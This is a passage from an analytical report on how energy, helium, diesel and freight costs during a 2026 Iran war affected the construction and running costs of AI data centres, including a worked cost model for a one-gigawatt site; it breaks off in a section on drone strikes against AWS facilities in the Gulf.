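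Oil's small effect was clearest in September, when Brent reached $131. Gas prices in the Mid-Atlantic, New York City and New England fell to their lowest levels in a year, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Power prices at most eastern and central hubs were also near the bottom of their yearly range. Power in PJM still cost up to $207 per MWh on some days, and California's power prices reached their highest level in a year. California's daily peak demand was also at its highest of the year, which is a likelier explanation for its prices than oil.

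### Capacity auctions and data centre demand

PJM sets its capacity price at auctions, usually well before the year customers pay it. The price rose about tenfold at the 2024 auction, and customers started paying it in June 2025. The capacity charges on 2026 bills therefore came from auctions held before the war.

The price in PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, which covers the year from June 2028, reached the legal maximum of $325 per MW per day (PJM, 2026). For a data centre that uses 1 MW around the clock, that comes to about $14 per MWh. The total was $16.4 billion, although utilities that own plants or have private contracts don't pay all of this. Even at the maximum price, PJM was 6,831 MW short of the supply it wants for reliability. The previous auction was the only other one in PJM's history with a shortfall of this kind.

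PJM says data centres are the main source of new demand. Before the December 2025 auction, it raised its peak demand forecast by about 5,250 MW, of which data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 MW (PJM, 2025).

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centres add to the auctions' cost by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them, including those planned but not yet built. By this estimate, data centres added $6.3 billion to the July auction (Egan, 2026, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs*). They added $29.4 billion over the last four auctions (Utility Dive, 2026), nearly half of the $63.6 billion total (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

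Data centres added $10.48 per MWh to bills for January to July 2026, or 9% of the total wholesale cost. This is more than six times the $1.64 that oil added to PJM's energy price. It probably underestimates what data centres cost other customers, because it leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute the monitor's explanation in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blaming PJM's auction design and the way it models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's planning model for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, and estimate that errors in the original will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Neither explanation involves Iran, and both can be partly right, because a badly designed auction makes any increase in demand more expensive.

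The next auction is due in December. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor and the state officials who represent ratepayers want PJM to postpone the auction until it has taken data centres out of the forecast. They argue that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### Contracts, special tariffs and on-site plants

A large company can protect itself from changes in the market price with a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a generator's electricity at agreed prices. Many PPAs are purely financial, meaning that the company and the generator both keep trading at the market price and settle the difference from the agreed price afterwards. Suppose a company and a wind farm agree on $50 per MWh. If the market price is $70, the wind farm pays the company $20 per MWh, and if it is $40, the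 company pays the wind farm $10. The company's net cost is $50 per MWh in both cases.

The protection is rarely complete. A data centre needs power at night and on calm days, when a solar or wind farm may produce nothing. The company then pays the market price. The generator may also be in an area where power is cheaper than at the data centre, so the two prices don't move together.

Nuclear plants fit data centres better because they run nearly all the time. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until 2042, a deal Talen expected to bring in about $18 billion in revenue. The plant does not burn gas, so a gas shortage does not raise its costs. In June 2026 PJM started helping large users and generators find each other for similar contracts, which it said often last 10 years or more.

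In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a special tariff for large users of AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. New data centres above 25 MW have to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The tariff protects other customers from paying for unused power lines, but it does not protect the data centre from fuel prices. It also makes cutting back less attractive, because a company that fills only half of a planned data centre would save on servers but still owe most of these charges.

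An on-site gas plant lets a company avoid waiting for a grid connection and can save it some capacity and transmission charges. But it also exposes the data centre directly to gas prices, unless the plant's owner or the gas supplier takes on that risk. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams began a $1.6 billion project to build two gas plants, totalling about 400 MW, for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio. If plants of this size ran all year at a heat rate of 7, a 30% rise in the Henry Hub gas price would add about $25 million a year to fuel costs, while Meta planned to spend at least $115 billion in 2026.

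### Promises and disclosures

Residents' anger about power bills has pressured the companies to pay more. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. In early March, days after the war began, all four companies signed a pledge at the White House to supply or pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need.

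By July, these promises had not changed how PJM divides its capacity costs. Joe Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Egan that the data centres were not paying the $6.3 billion themselves: "This is a cost being imposed on all customers." If the companies keep their word, their power costs will rise, perhaps by a lot, because power plants and lines are in short supply. That would happen even if oil were cheap.

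Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the four companies have protected themselves against higher energy prices. In their annual reports, the companies usually warn in general terms about the supply and cost of energy. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025, for example, lists "predictable energy" among the things its data centres depend on. In the sections on market risk, the companies usually estimate how a given change in exchange rates would affect their results, but they give no such estimate for electricity prices. They also do not publish the share of their power that they buy at fixed prices.

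### Where the exposure is larger

Teneo, a consulting firm that advises chief executives, published rough estimates in March of what a two-month interruption of Gulf gas exports would do. Teneo's *Global Gas and Power Market Impacts from the Iranian Conflict* (2026) expected these increases:

| Region | Gas price | Wholesale power price |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15–50% | less than 10% to 30% |
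| United Kingdom | 60–120% (Europe) | 25–100% |
| Germany | 60–120% (Europe) | 20–60% |
| Japan | 40–120% | 20–60% |

The interruption lasted longer than two months, but the price of American gas did not follow the forecast. It fell by 6% between February and May, while prices rose by 44% in Europe and 66% in Asia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Iran Conflict on Natural Gas Prices* (2026). Teneo's forecast was about right for Asia and somewhat too pessimistic for Europe. Teneo probably overestimated how much more gas American terminals could export.

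Teneo argues that power prices rise most where gas often sets the price and where that gas comes by ship. Britain is vulnerable on both counts, and in March gas set its power price in nearly every hour. Germany, Japan and South Korea have more coal plants they can use instead of gas.

A data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 MWh a year. If an efficient gas plant set the price in every hour, the rise in gas prices between the closure and late April would have added about $24 million a year to its bill in Europe and $33 million in north-east Asia. These are high estimates, because other plants set the price in some hours and many companies have PPAs. In the United States, the same calculation gives a small saving.

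Singapore is more exposed than any of these countries because it makes about 95% of its electricity from gas and imports all of that gas. Many Asian gas contracts also tie the price of gas to the price of oil, usually with a delay of a few months. Expensive crude can therefore raise power prices in Singapore and Japan even if their gas isn't shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. This link between oil prices and data centres' electricity bills is mostly missing in the United States.

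New England is the main American exception, mostly in winter. Its pipelines can't carry enough gas for both heating and power plants on very cold days, so the region also relies on oil and imported LNG, for which it pays world prices. In 2025 its average power price rose by $29 per MWh, the most of any major American hub, because the price of gas in the Northeast had doubled. The region had plenty of cheap pipeline gas in the summer of 2026, so its exposure to world prices wasn't tested then. A long cold spell this winter would test it for the first time since the war began.

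## How much of an AI data centre's cost is electricity

Electricity makes up roughly a tenth of the yearly cost of a new AI data centre in the United States. Most of the rest is depreciation on servers. A 30% rise in the price of power therefore raises the total cost by about 3%, and a data centre with plenty of customers earns enough revenue to cover the increase in about three days. Getting a power supply is often harder than paying for it, as developers in Texas found in August 2026.

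### One gigawatt, worked through

Companies now usually describe the size of an AI data centre by the power it can draw. A one-gigawatt site is very large. S&P Global compares that much power to the electricity use of 750,000 American homes.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size and cost of data centres from satellite images and permits, gives a construction cost of $38 billion per GW of IT power. IT power is the power that the servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Of that cost, $26 billion is for the servers and network, and $12 billion is for the buildings, land and utility connections.

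Alphabet splits its spending in nearly the same way. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went to data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years, according to the earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Depreciating the servers over six years and everything else over 20 gives the site an annual depreciation of about $4.9 billion.

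The electricity bill depends on how hard the servers work. Epoch AI has a separate model of yearly costs, which assumes that they draw 71% of their maximum on average and that cooling and other equipment add 14% to that. The site's yearly consumption is then:

1,000 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 million MWh

The model's power price is $83.40 per MWh, an average of 2024 industrial prices weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects.

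| Item | Cost to build | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion | 6 years | $4.33 billion |
| Buildings, land and utility connections | $12 billion | 20 years | $0.60 billion |
| Electricity | | | $0.59 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | | $5.52 billion |

Electricity is 11% of the total. A 30% rise in the price of power adds $0.18 billion, or 3.2%.

Otto's example was a 30% jump in energy prices, which is not the same as a 30% jump in electricity prices. If only American gas became 30% more expensive, electricity would cost about $7 more per MWh. That would add about $50 million a year to this site's bill, less than 1% of its yearly cost.

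If the four companies had spent all $635 billion on data centres at Epoch AI's price, they would have added about 17 GW of capacity. A 30% rise in power prices would add about $3 billion a year to the electricity bill at those sites, less than half a per cent of what they cost to build. The companies' total bill would rise by more because they also have many older data centres, but they would pay that extra amount whether or not they built new ones.

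The $5.52 billion leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect on $38 billion. Epoch AI includes it by counting 24% of the servers' cost and 13% of the buildings' cost each year, compared with about 17% and 5% under straight-line depreciation. This comes to about $7.8 billion a year. Electricity and small amounts for maintenance, staff, taxes and water bring Epoch AI's total to $8.5 billion. Electricity is 7% of that total, so a 30% rise in its price adds about 2%.

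Electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost by either measure. Depreciation is better for predicting what a company will report to shareholders, and the higher total is better for deciding whether to build.

### Changing the assumptions

Estimates of the construction cost range from $25 billion to $47 billion per GW. S&P Global gives $25 billion to $30 billion, as of September 2025, for a data centre that mostly runs finished AI models instead of training new ones. Epoch AI previously used $44 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the highest figure, for a newer generation of Nvidia equipment than Epoch AI's cost model covers.

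Some of this spread probably comes from different definitions of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's $38 billion figure falls to about $30 billion if the gigawatt covers the whole site, because cooling uses part of it and the rest can power fewer servers.

The first row of the table below is the example above, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. The rows for cheaper and more expensive construction keep the same split between servers and buildings.

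| Case | Electricity per year | Share of yearly cost | Added by 30% dearer power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, $83 per MWh | $0.59 billion | 11% | 3.2% |
| Servers work harder, at 90% of maximum | $0.75 billion | 13% | 4.0% |
| PJM's wholesale cost in 2026, $117 per MWh | $0.83 billion | 14% | 4.3% |
| High-price region, $150 per MWh | $1.06 billion | 18% | 5.3% |
| Power price doubles to $167 per MWh | $1.18 billion | 19% | 5.8% |
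| Construction costs $25 billion | $0.59 billion | 15% | 4.6% |
| Construction costs $47 billion | $0.59 billion | 9% | 2.7% |
| Servers last 3 years | $0.59 billion | 6% | 1.8% |
| Servers already fully depreciated | $0.59 billion | 50% | 15% |

The base price is probably too low for 2026, at least in the Mid-Atlantic. PJM's wholesale cost averaged $117 per MWh from January to July. The increase from the same months of 2025 would add about $260 million a year to this site's costs, more than a 30% rise in the base price would.

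The price of $150 per MWh comes from the brokerage firm Bernstein. At that price, using a full gigawatt continuously costs $1.3 billion a year, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on the finance site Investing.com. The price is a reasonable approximation for Europe in the spring of 2026, when the gas alone cost an efficient power plant about $104 per MWh. The rise in European gas prices between the closure of the strait and late April would have added at most about $190 million a year to the site's bill, or about 3% of its yearly cost. Even in Europe, then, the shock was fairly small compared with the cost of the servers.

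How long the servers last affects the yearly cost much more than any of these power prices. Epoch AI's yearly total is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. The $6 billion difference is ten times the electricity bill. Nobody knows yet how long the current generation of AI chips will be worth running.

The last row of the table is the exception, because after six years the servers have no value left in the accounts and electricity is half the cost of keeping the site going. A company could well switch old servers off in a year of high power prices. But it would then want newer ones that do more work with the same electricity, so high power prices are a reason to spend more on chips when equipment is old. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, uses "tokens per watt per dollar" as a measure of efficiency, according to S&P Global's account of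 the company's January earnings call. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

Electricity would cost as much as depreciation on a new site only if power reached about $700 per MWh, more than eight times the base price. Even in stormy January 2026, PJM's energy price averaged only $155 per MWh. If gas plants set the price and nothing else changed, gas would have to reach about $91 per MMBtu to push power to $700, compared with the $16 that buyers in north-east Asia were paying in late April.

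### What a gigawatt earns

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that AI computing capacity can bring in around $1.76 billion per GW per month, Utility Dive reported in August. That is $21 billion a year, about 36 times the electricity bill in the base case. The company pays $83 for each MWh and takes in about $3,000 from it.

This estimate may be too high, since at that rate revenue would exceed the cost of construction in less than two years. It also fits Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of their capacity, better than Meta, which has mostly used its data centres for its own products and can't easily say what a gigawatt earns. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact number. At half the estimated revenue, electricity would still be less than 6% of sales. At a quarter, revenue would not cover the rest of the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost even if the electricity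 were free.

Suppose a company can either wait a year for a grid connection and pay $83 per MWh, or start now with an on-site power plant and pay twice as much. Starting now adds $0.59 billion to its electricity bill for the year, but brings in $21 billion of revenue a year earlier, against total costs of about $9.1 billion including the more expensive power. Waiting is even worse if the servers are already in the building, because they lose value while earning nothing.

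On these figures the site could pay more than $1,800 per MWh and still cover all its costs, including the return on capital.

Waiting does not always lose the whole sum, because customers may still be there a year later and chips bought later will be better. The argument for paying more for electricity is strong only while AI capacity is short, because customers who cannot get it from one company will look for it at another. S&P Global reported in March that demand for AI capacity at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft still exceeded supply, and called power the "primary resource constraint". If the shortage ended, the companies would become much more careful about what they pay for electricity, but the end of the shortage would itself be a better reason to cut their budgets than the price of power.

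### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects that had asked to connect to the state's main grid. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), then delayed its review of the first group of projects under a new connection process. Requests to connect had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Abbott wrote that about 90% of the new requests came from data centres.

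Abbott wanted to know whether each project would supply its own power or depend on the grid, how much water it would use and what tax breaks or grants it would receive. A project that failed to comply "must be denied", so offering to pay more for electricity would not have helped.

BloombergNEF calculated that the pause affected almost 50 GW of projects, about 20% of everything planned in the United States. Most were at an early stage, and the firm had expected only about 1.2 GW to start up in ERCOT's area between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. It estimated that data centres could lose up to $8 billion of revenue by the end of that period, assuming that 60% of the delayed capacity, or 0.72 GW, was for AI. The maximum loss equals a little over six months of revenue from that AI capacity. A 30% rise in the price of power would add about $0.13 billion to its costs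 over a full year.

The pause was milder than it first appeared. State regulators allowed ERCOT to keep processing requests during the audit, according to Pillsbury, a law firm that advises developers. But the firm told developers not to count on a connection, a loan or a construction date until they had cleared the audit. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). ERCOT hoped to complete it by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

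*Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that Texas environmental regulators were reviewing data centre permits again by mid-November. A site needs a grid connection as well as those permits, so resuming the reviews did not by itself connect any data centres. New York had gone further in July, halting new approvals for up to a year while it wrote rules for data centres.

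Developers can still pay for some access. Pillsbury advised that projects fit the governor's policy better if they bring their own power plants or can reduce their use when the grid is short of power. A developer with its own gas plant has to buy the gas, but at American prices this costs little compared with leaving the data centre idle.

### What happened in 2022

Gas prices had soared once before in the cloud era, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut gas supplies to Europe. That October, two of the four companies told investors roughly how much the higher prices had cost them.

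In its fiscal year to June 2023, Microsoft expected to pay over $800 million more for energy than it had planned (Microsoft, 2022). Amy Hood, the finance chief, told analysts to assume about $250 million of extra cost in each of the three remaining quarters. That quarterly amount was a little over 1% of Microsoft's operating income in the quarter it had just reported, which was about $21.5 billion. Most of the extra cost was in Europe, according to Fortune (2022).

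Hood said that energy costs were the main reason for lower margins at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and they still reduced cloud margins the following quarter. Capital spending was $6.6 billion in the first of those quarters, and Hood still expected it to rise in the next. She said that data centre investment followed customer demand. Microsoft planned to save money instead by keeping the number of employees almost flat from one quarter to the next.

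Nadella presented expensive energy as a reason to buy from Microsoft, because customers who moved their computing to the cloud would have less energy-price risk to manage themselves.

By 2022, energy prices at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had more than doubled in about two years. Finance chief Brian Olsavsky said in Amazon's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022) that this had cut the division's profit margin by about two percentage points. On quarterly sales of $20.5 billion, that is about $400 million.

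Olsavsky's figures also provide a check on the one-gigawatt example. If AWS used about the same electricity per dollar of sales as before, and a price that more than doubled added two points of cost, then energy was slightly less than 2% of sales before the rise and less than 4% after it. In the example, electricity is 2.8% of BloombergNEF's revenue estimate. The match is partly luck, because AWS mostly sold ordinary cloud computing in 2022, with cheaper servers and different prices, but it suggests that the example has not left out a large part of the power bill.

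Amazon expected to invest about $60 billion in 2022, roughly the same as in 2021. Spending on warehouses and transport fell by about $10 billion, while spending on technology rose by about $10 billion. Most of the technology spending was for AWS, the part of the company with the energy problem.

Amazon's warehouse cuts are still the closest thing in 2022 to what Otto feared. Olsavsky said the company had cut about a third of its initial capital budget for the year and was building fewer warehouses because it had overestimated demand. He also said inflation, fuel prices and energy costs were slowing Amazon's sales, as consumers and businesses watched their spending. AWS sales grew 28% in the third quarter, but only about 25% towards its end. Energy prices were hurting Amazon through weaker demand as well as through its electricity bill, and a company has good reason to build less when it expects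 weaker demand.

### When power would matter more

All of this assumes a company with good margins that owns its data centres. The best argument that power matters more is that a cost can be small relative to revenue but large relative to profit.

AWS had an operating margin of 26.3% in the third quarter of 2022, according to Futurum Group's *Amazon Q3 2022 Revenues Rises to $127.1B, Up 15% from Q2 2021*. If the one-gigawatt site earned that margin on its $5.52 billion of yearly costs, it would make a profit of about $2 billion, and a 30% rise in the price of power would cut that profit by 9%. If competition pushed the margin down to 5%, profit would be $0.29 billion, and the same rise would cut it by 61%. At that margin, an operator that had borrowed most of the $38 billion would probably lose money after interest, even without the rise.

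So power prices could decide whether a weak operator survives, but only after falling computing prices had caused most of its financial trouble. The four companies were far from that position in 2026 because computing capacity was scarce.

A data centre landlord is more exposed to electricity prices than a firm that owns its servers. The landlord builds and runs the site, but tenants supply their own chips. It therefore has the same $0.59 billion electricity bill but only $0.60 billion of depreciation, so electricity is about half of its yearly cost. If it has promised tenants a fixed price that includes power, a 30% rise in electricity prices adds 15% to its costs. Leases for large sites commonly pass the power bill on to the tenant, who is then as exposed to price rises as a firm that owns both the site and the servers.

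The four companies also rent data centres. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet started, according to Fitzgerald. If a landlord with a fixed-price contract ran out of money because of its power bill, the tenant could get its building late, which would delay the tenant's spending into another year. This would closely resemble the postponement in Otto's note from Houston, but the tenant's own electricity bill would have little to do with it.

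The companies also have less spare cash than in 2022. Microsoft had $16.9 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in the quarter when it reported the higher energy costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, so it has to find the money for any extra cost, including electricity. But Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects that quarter. A 30% rise in the price of power at a one-gigawatt site would cost it about $44 million a quarter, which it could cover by delaying a tiny fraction of its server orders.

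Power prices probably affect where the companies build more than whether they build. A difference of $20 per MWh between two regions is worth about $140 million a year at a one-gigawatt site, or $2.8 billion over 20 years. That is enough to matter when two sites are otherwise similar and both can get a grid connection. Expensive gas in Europe is therefore more likely to lead a company to build a data centre in another region than to cancel it.

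## Chips, helium, construction fuel and sites in the Gulf

Servers and networking equipment account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre. If the war made them 4% more expensive, the site would cost about $1 billion more, roughly what a 30% rise in electricity prices would add over six years. A small rise in chip prices could therefore affect the companies' budgets more than a large rise in power prices.

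Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and most of the memory they use comes from South Korea. Both countries import gas and helium from the Gulf. The war made gas and helium more expensive in 2026, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the supply of AI chips. The clearest physical damage was to Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

### Taiwan's imported gas

Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. The main producer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and others. TSMC uses 9% of the island's electricity.

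In 2025 Taiwan generated nearly 48% of its electricity from LNG, and 34% of that LNG came from Qatar. About 16% of its electricity therefore depended on Qatari gas, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo for the French research institute Ifri. Taiwan keeps only 11 days of gas in reserve.

In March the consultancy Oxford Economics said that the government could give chipmakers priority for a while, but that a long war would inevitably disrupt their production, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*. Shawn Kim, head of Asian technology research at Morgan Stanley, told Bloomberg that a disruption in the strait "wouldn't automatically halt chip production" but could affect power costs and materials, Taipei Times (2026) reported.

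Taiwan avoided a shortage by buying gas elsewhere. CPC, the state company that imports all of the island's LNG, obtained cargoes from the United States and Australia, including some originally meant for Japan and South Korea. Simorre writes that those two countries reportedly agreed, partly because they wanted chip production to continue. Taiwan also burned more coal, according to *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market* (Ong, 2026). By early May it had secured enough gas to last through September and had not run short of electricity since the war began, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

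According to the news site Domino Theory, Taiwan buys 70% to 80% of its LNG on long-term contracts, which normally protect it from sudden price rises. But QatarEnergy had declared force majeure, so CPC had to replace Qatari cargoes at higher spot prices. In April, CPC raised the price of gas for power plants by 42%.

### Who paid for it

In August the state electricity company, Taipower, estimated that its fuel would cost over NT$120 billion (US$3.8 billion) more in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The increase is more than one and a half times Taipower's 2025 profit.

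Taipower's customers have paid none of this so far. In March a government committee rejected even Taipower's proposed 1.79% increase in electricity rates (Taipei Times, *Taipower to freeze power rate for 6 months*, 2026). In September the economics ministry froze rates again, citing the need to stabilise prices and support industry (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan freezes electricity rates to support economy*, 2026). Local elections in November also made an increase unattractive. The freeze lasts through December, and the ministry is seeking NT$71.1 billion of government money to cover part of the cost (Liu, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*, 2026).

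Taiwanese taxpayers are therefore paying a cost that might otherwise have reached chipmakers and, through them, American technology companies. But the cost to TSMC would have been small. If Taipower had divided the whole NT$120 billion among its customers by electricity use, TSMC's 9% share would have been about $340 million, or 0.2% of the roughly $176 billion in revenue it expects in 2026.

Rates could still rise in 2027, since Taipower can't absorb losses on this scale indefinitely. In October business groups asked the government to support the state energy companies and to restart nuclear plants sooner (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take several months to a year and a half.

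### TSMC's results during the war

TSMC's results are the best evidence of whether the crisis affected the supply of AI chips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, would fall if energy or materials became much more expensive and TSMC could not raise its prices.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Planned capex for 2026, when it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
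| October–December 2025 | $33.7 billion | 62.3% | $52–56 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $35.9 billion | 66.2% | near the top of $52–56 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $40.2 billion | 67.7% | $60–64 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | $60–64 billion |

The third-quarter figures are from 张's (2026) account of TSMC's October investor call, in *台积电法说会*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes that quarter's fall in margin to larger shipments of TSMC's newest type of chip, which is less profitable at first. TSMC had predicted this in July.

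Revenue can rise because of higher prices as well as higher output. But TSMC also said it used more of its factory capacity in each of the first two quarters, which would be hard to do if it were short of power or gas.

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the war would probably make certain chemicals and gases more expensive, but that it was "too early to quantify the impact". Three months later, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he no longer listed these costs among the factors that would affect profits, probably because they were too small to mention.

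Demand had grown so fast that customers still could not get all the chips they wanted. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the company's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins chips together, was tight enough to limit customers' growth.

Wei also said that TSMC monitors the construction of AI data centres, down to the racks, to ensure its chips do not end up in storage. If the four companies had been postponing data centres because of energy prices, TSMC would probably have been among the first to notice. TSMC instead raised its planned investment by about $8 billion.

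### South Korea and memory

Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. South Korea depends less on LNG than Taiwan does. It generates a little over a quarter of its electricity from gas and about a third from nuclear plants, and it can store much more gas than Taiwan can.

South Korea's government was more worried about materials. It began monitoring 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment that come largely from the Middle East. One is bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits. South Korea buys 90% of its imported bromine from Israel, according to Tom's Hardware.

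The four companies faced much higher memory prices in 2026, mainly because of demand from AI data centres. On TSMC's July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%. If expensive energy or helium had caused the price rise, memory makers' own costs would have risen and their margins would not have been so high.

### Helium

Helium caused more alarm than any other material. Etching a chip heats the silicon wafer, so chipmakers pass helium through the gap between the wafer and its holder to carry the heat away evenly. They also use it to find leaks in their equipment, because its atoms are small enough to escape through tiny holes. No other gas can replace it on a large scale.

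Natural gas often contains a little helium. When an LNG plant cools the gas, nearly everything else turns to liquid first, which makes the helium easy to collect. Qatar's LNG plants supplied about a third of the world's helium in 2025, and that supply ended when the plants stopped.

Tom's Hardware calls South Korea "by far the most exposed country" because 64.7% of its helium imports came from Qatar in 2025. However, Simorre's customs data put Taiwan's share at about 86%, although that figure includes a few other gases that make up very little of the total.

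Helium was also hard to transport, because the closure of the strait stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry it as a liquid. "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore," said Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*. He thought it could take months to move the containers, refill them and deliver the gas.

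Estimates of how long chipmakers' helium would last varied widely. Richard Brook, another consultant, said they could store about six weeks' supply. Firstpost (2026) cited suppliers who thought Samsung and SK hynix had four to six months of stock. The longer estimate may include helium that distributors were holding for the chipmakers.

Hutcheson (2026) reports in *The Chip Insider®–The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* that ten weeks into the war, it still had no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, had predicted this in March, so he was judging his own forecast. But TSMC's results for the next two quarters are consistent with his assessment, at least for advanced chips.

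Chipmakers got through the shortage in several ways:

- **Recycling.** TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, so it has to buy only the remaining 10% to 20%. It had expanded its recycling after earlier shortages.
- **Other suppliers.** The United States and Canada together produced 46% of the world's helium in 2025. Intel and the American memory company Micron already bought most of theirs from US sources.
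- **Priority.** Helium suppliers ration a shortage according to how important each use is, and chipmaking ranks high, Kornbluth told Fortune (2026).

The price of helium rose, and in some cases nearly doubled. GlobalFoundries, which makes older types of chips rather than the leading AI processors, expected this to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. If all server suppliers raised their prices by 0.5% to cover such costs, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $130 million, or 0.3%, more to build. This estimate is probably too high, because chips are only part of a server's cost and AI chips are expensive compared with the helium used to make them.

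Smaller chipmakers had a harder time because they do not always have the equipment to recycle helium. Liu Pei-Chen, a semiconductor expert at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, told Simorre that these firms faced longer waits, higher production costs and, in some cases, lower margins. In April some people in the industry thought that carmakers and electronics companies could run short of cheaper chips if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, which it did. But a severe shortage might have left the four companies relatively well supplied, because chipmakers would have used their remaining helium for their most profitable products, including AI chips.

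The strait could fully reopen before Qatar's helium exports recover. Iranian strikes on Ras Laffan cut those exports by about 14% and Qatar's LNG capacity by about 17%, and QatarEnergy expects repairs to take three to five years. Qatar supplied a third of the world's helium, so the lasting loss is nearly 5% of world supply, which other producers can probably replace.

### Diesel and freight

Diesel became the most expensive fuel in the United States, and building a data centre takes a lot of it. Excavators, cranes and concrete trucks run on it. Contractors also pay for it indirectly, through the cost of delivering steel, cement and electrical equipment.

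Even so, the effect on the total cost is probably small. In Epoch AI's example, buildings, land and utility connections cost $12 billion per gigawatt. If diesel normally makes up 2% of that, or $240 million, doubling its price would raise the cost of the whole site by 0.6%. The actual price rise between 2025 and September 2026 was smaller than that. The 2% is an assumption, but even with a 5% share, the total cost would rise by less than 2%.

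An increase of this size would be difficult to find in the companies' accounts. Data centre builders were also competing for electricians, transformers and turbines, and demand raised the cost of all three.

Data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. A large generator burns about 70 gallons per MWh. At September's average price of $6.29 a gallon, the fuel costs $440 per MWh, about five times the price of grid power in Epoch AI's example. A one-gigawatt site that ran entirely on its generators for 20 hours a year, including tests, would spend about $7 million on diesel, compared with about $5.5 billion on its other yearly costs.

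Diesel would matter much more if a data centre ran on it for months while waiting for a grid connection. Even then, its cost of $440 per MWh is far below the roughly $1,800 the site could afford to pay while AI capacity is scarce. Local air pollution limits would probably stop a company from doing this before the price did.

Freight matters even less for servers, because they are valuable for their weight. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and costs roughly $3 million. Flying it at $10 a kilogram would cost $14,000, so if freight rates doubled, the rack would cost about 0.5% more. Flights from Taiwan to the United States cross the Pacific, so the closure of Gulf airspace did not block them. Heavy equipment such as transformers goes by sea. It costs less per tonne than servers, so shipping rates affect its total cost more, but it is a much smaller part of the budget.

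Expensive diesel and freight probably raised building costs slightly. They are unlikely to have delayed construction, because contractors in the United States could still buy fuel.

### Damage to data centres in the Gulf

The war directly affected one of the four companies, Amazon. On 1 March, the second day of the war, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire. On 2 March it confirmed that they were drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

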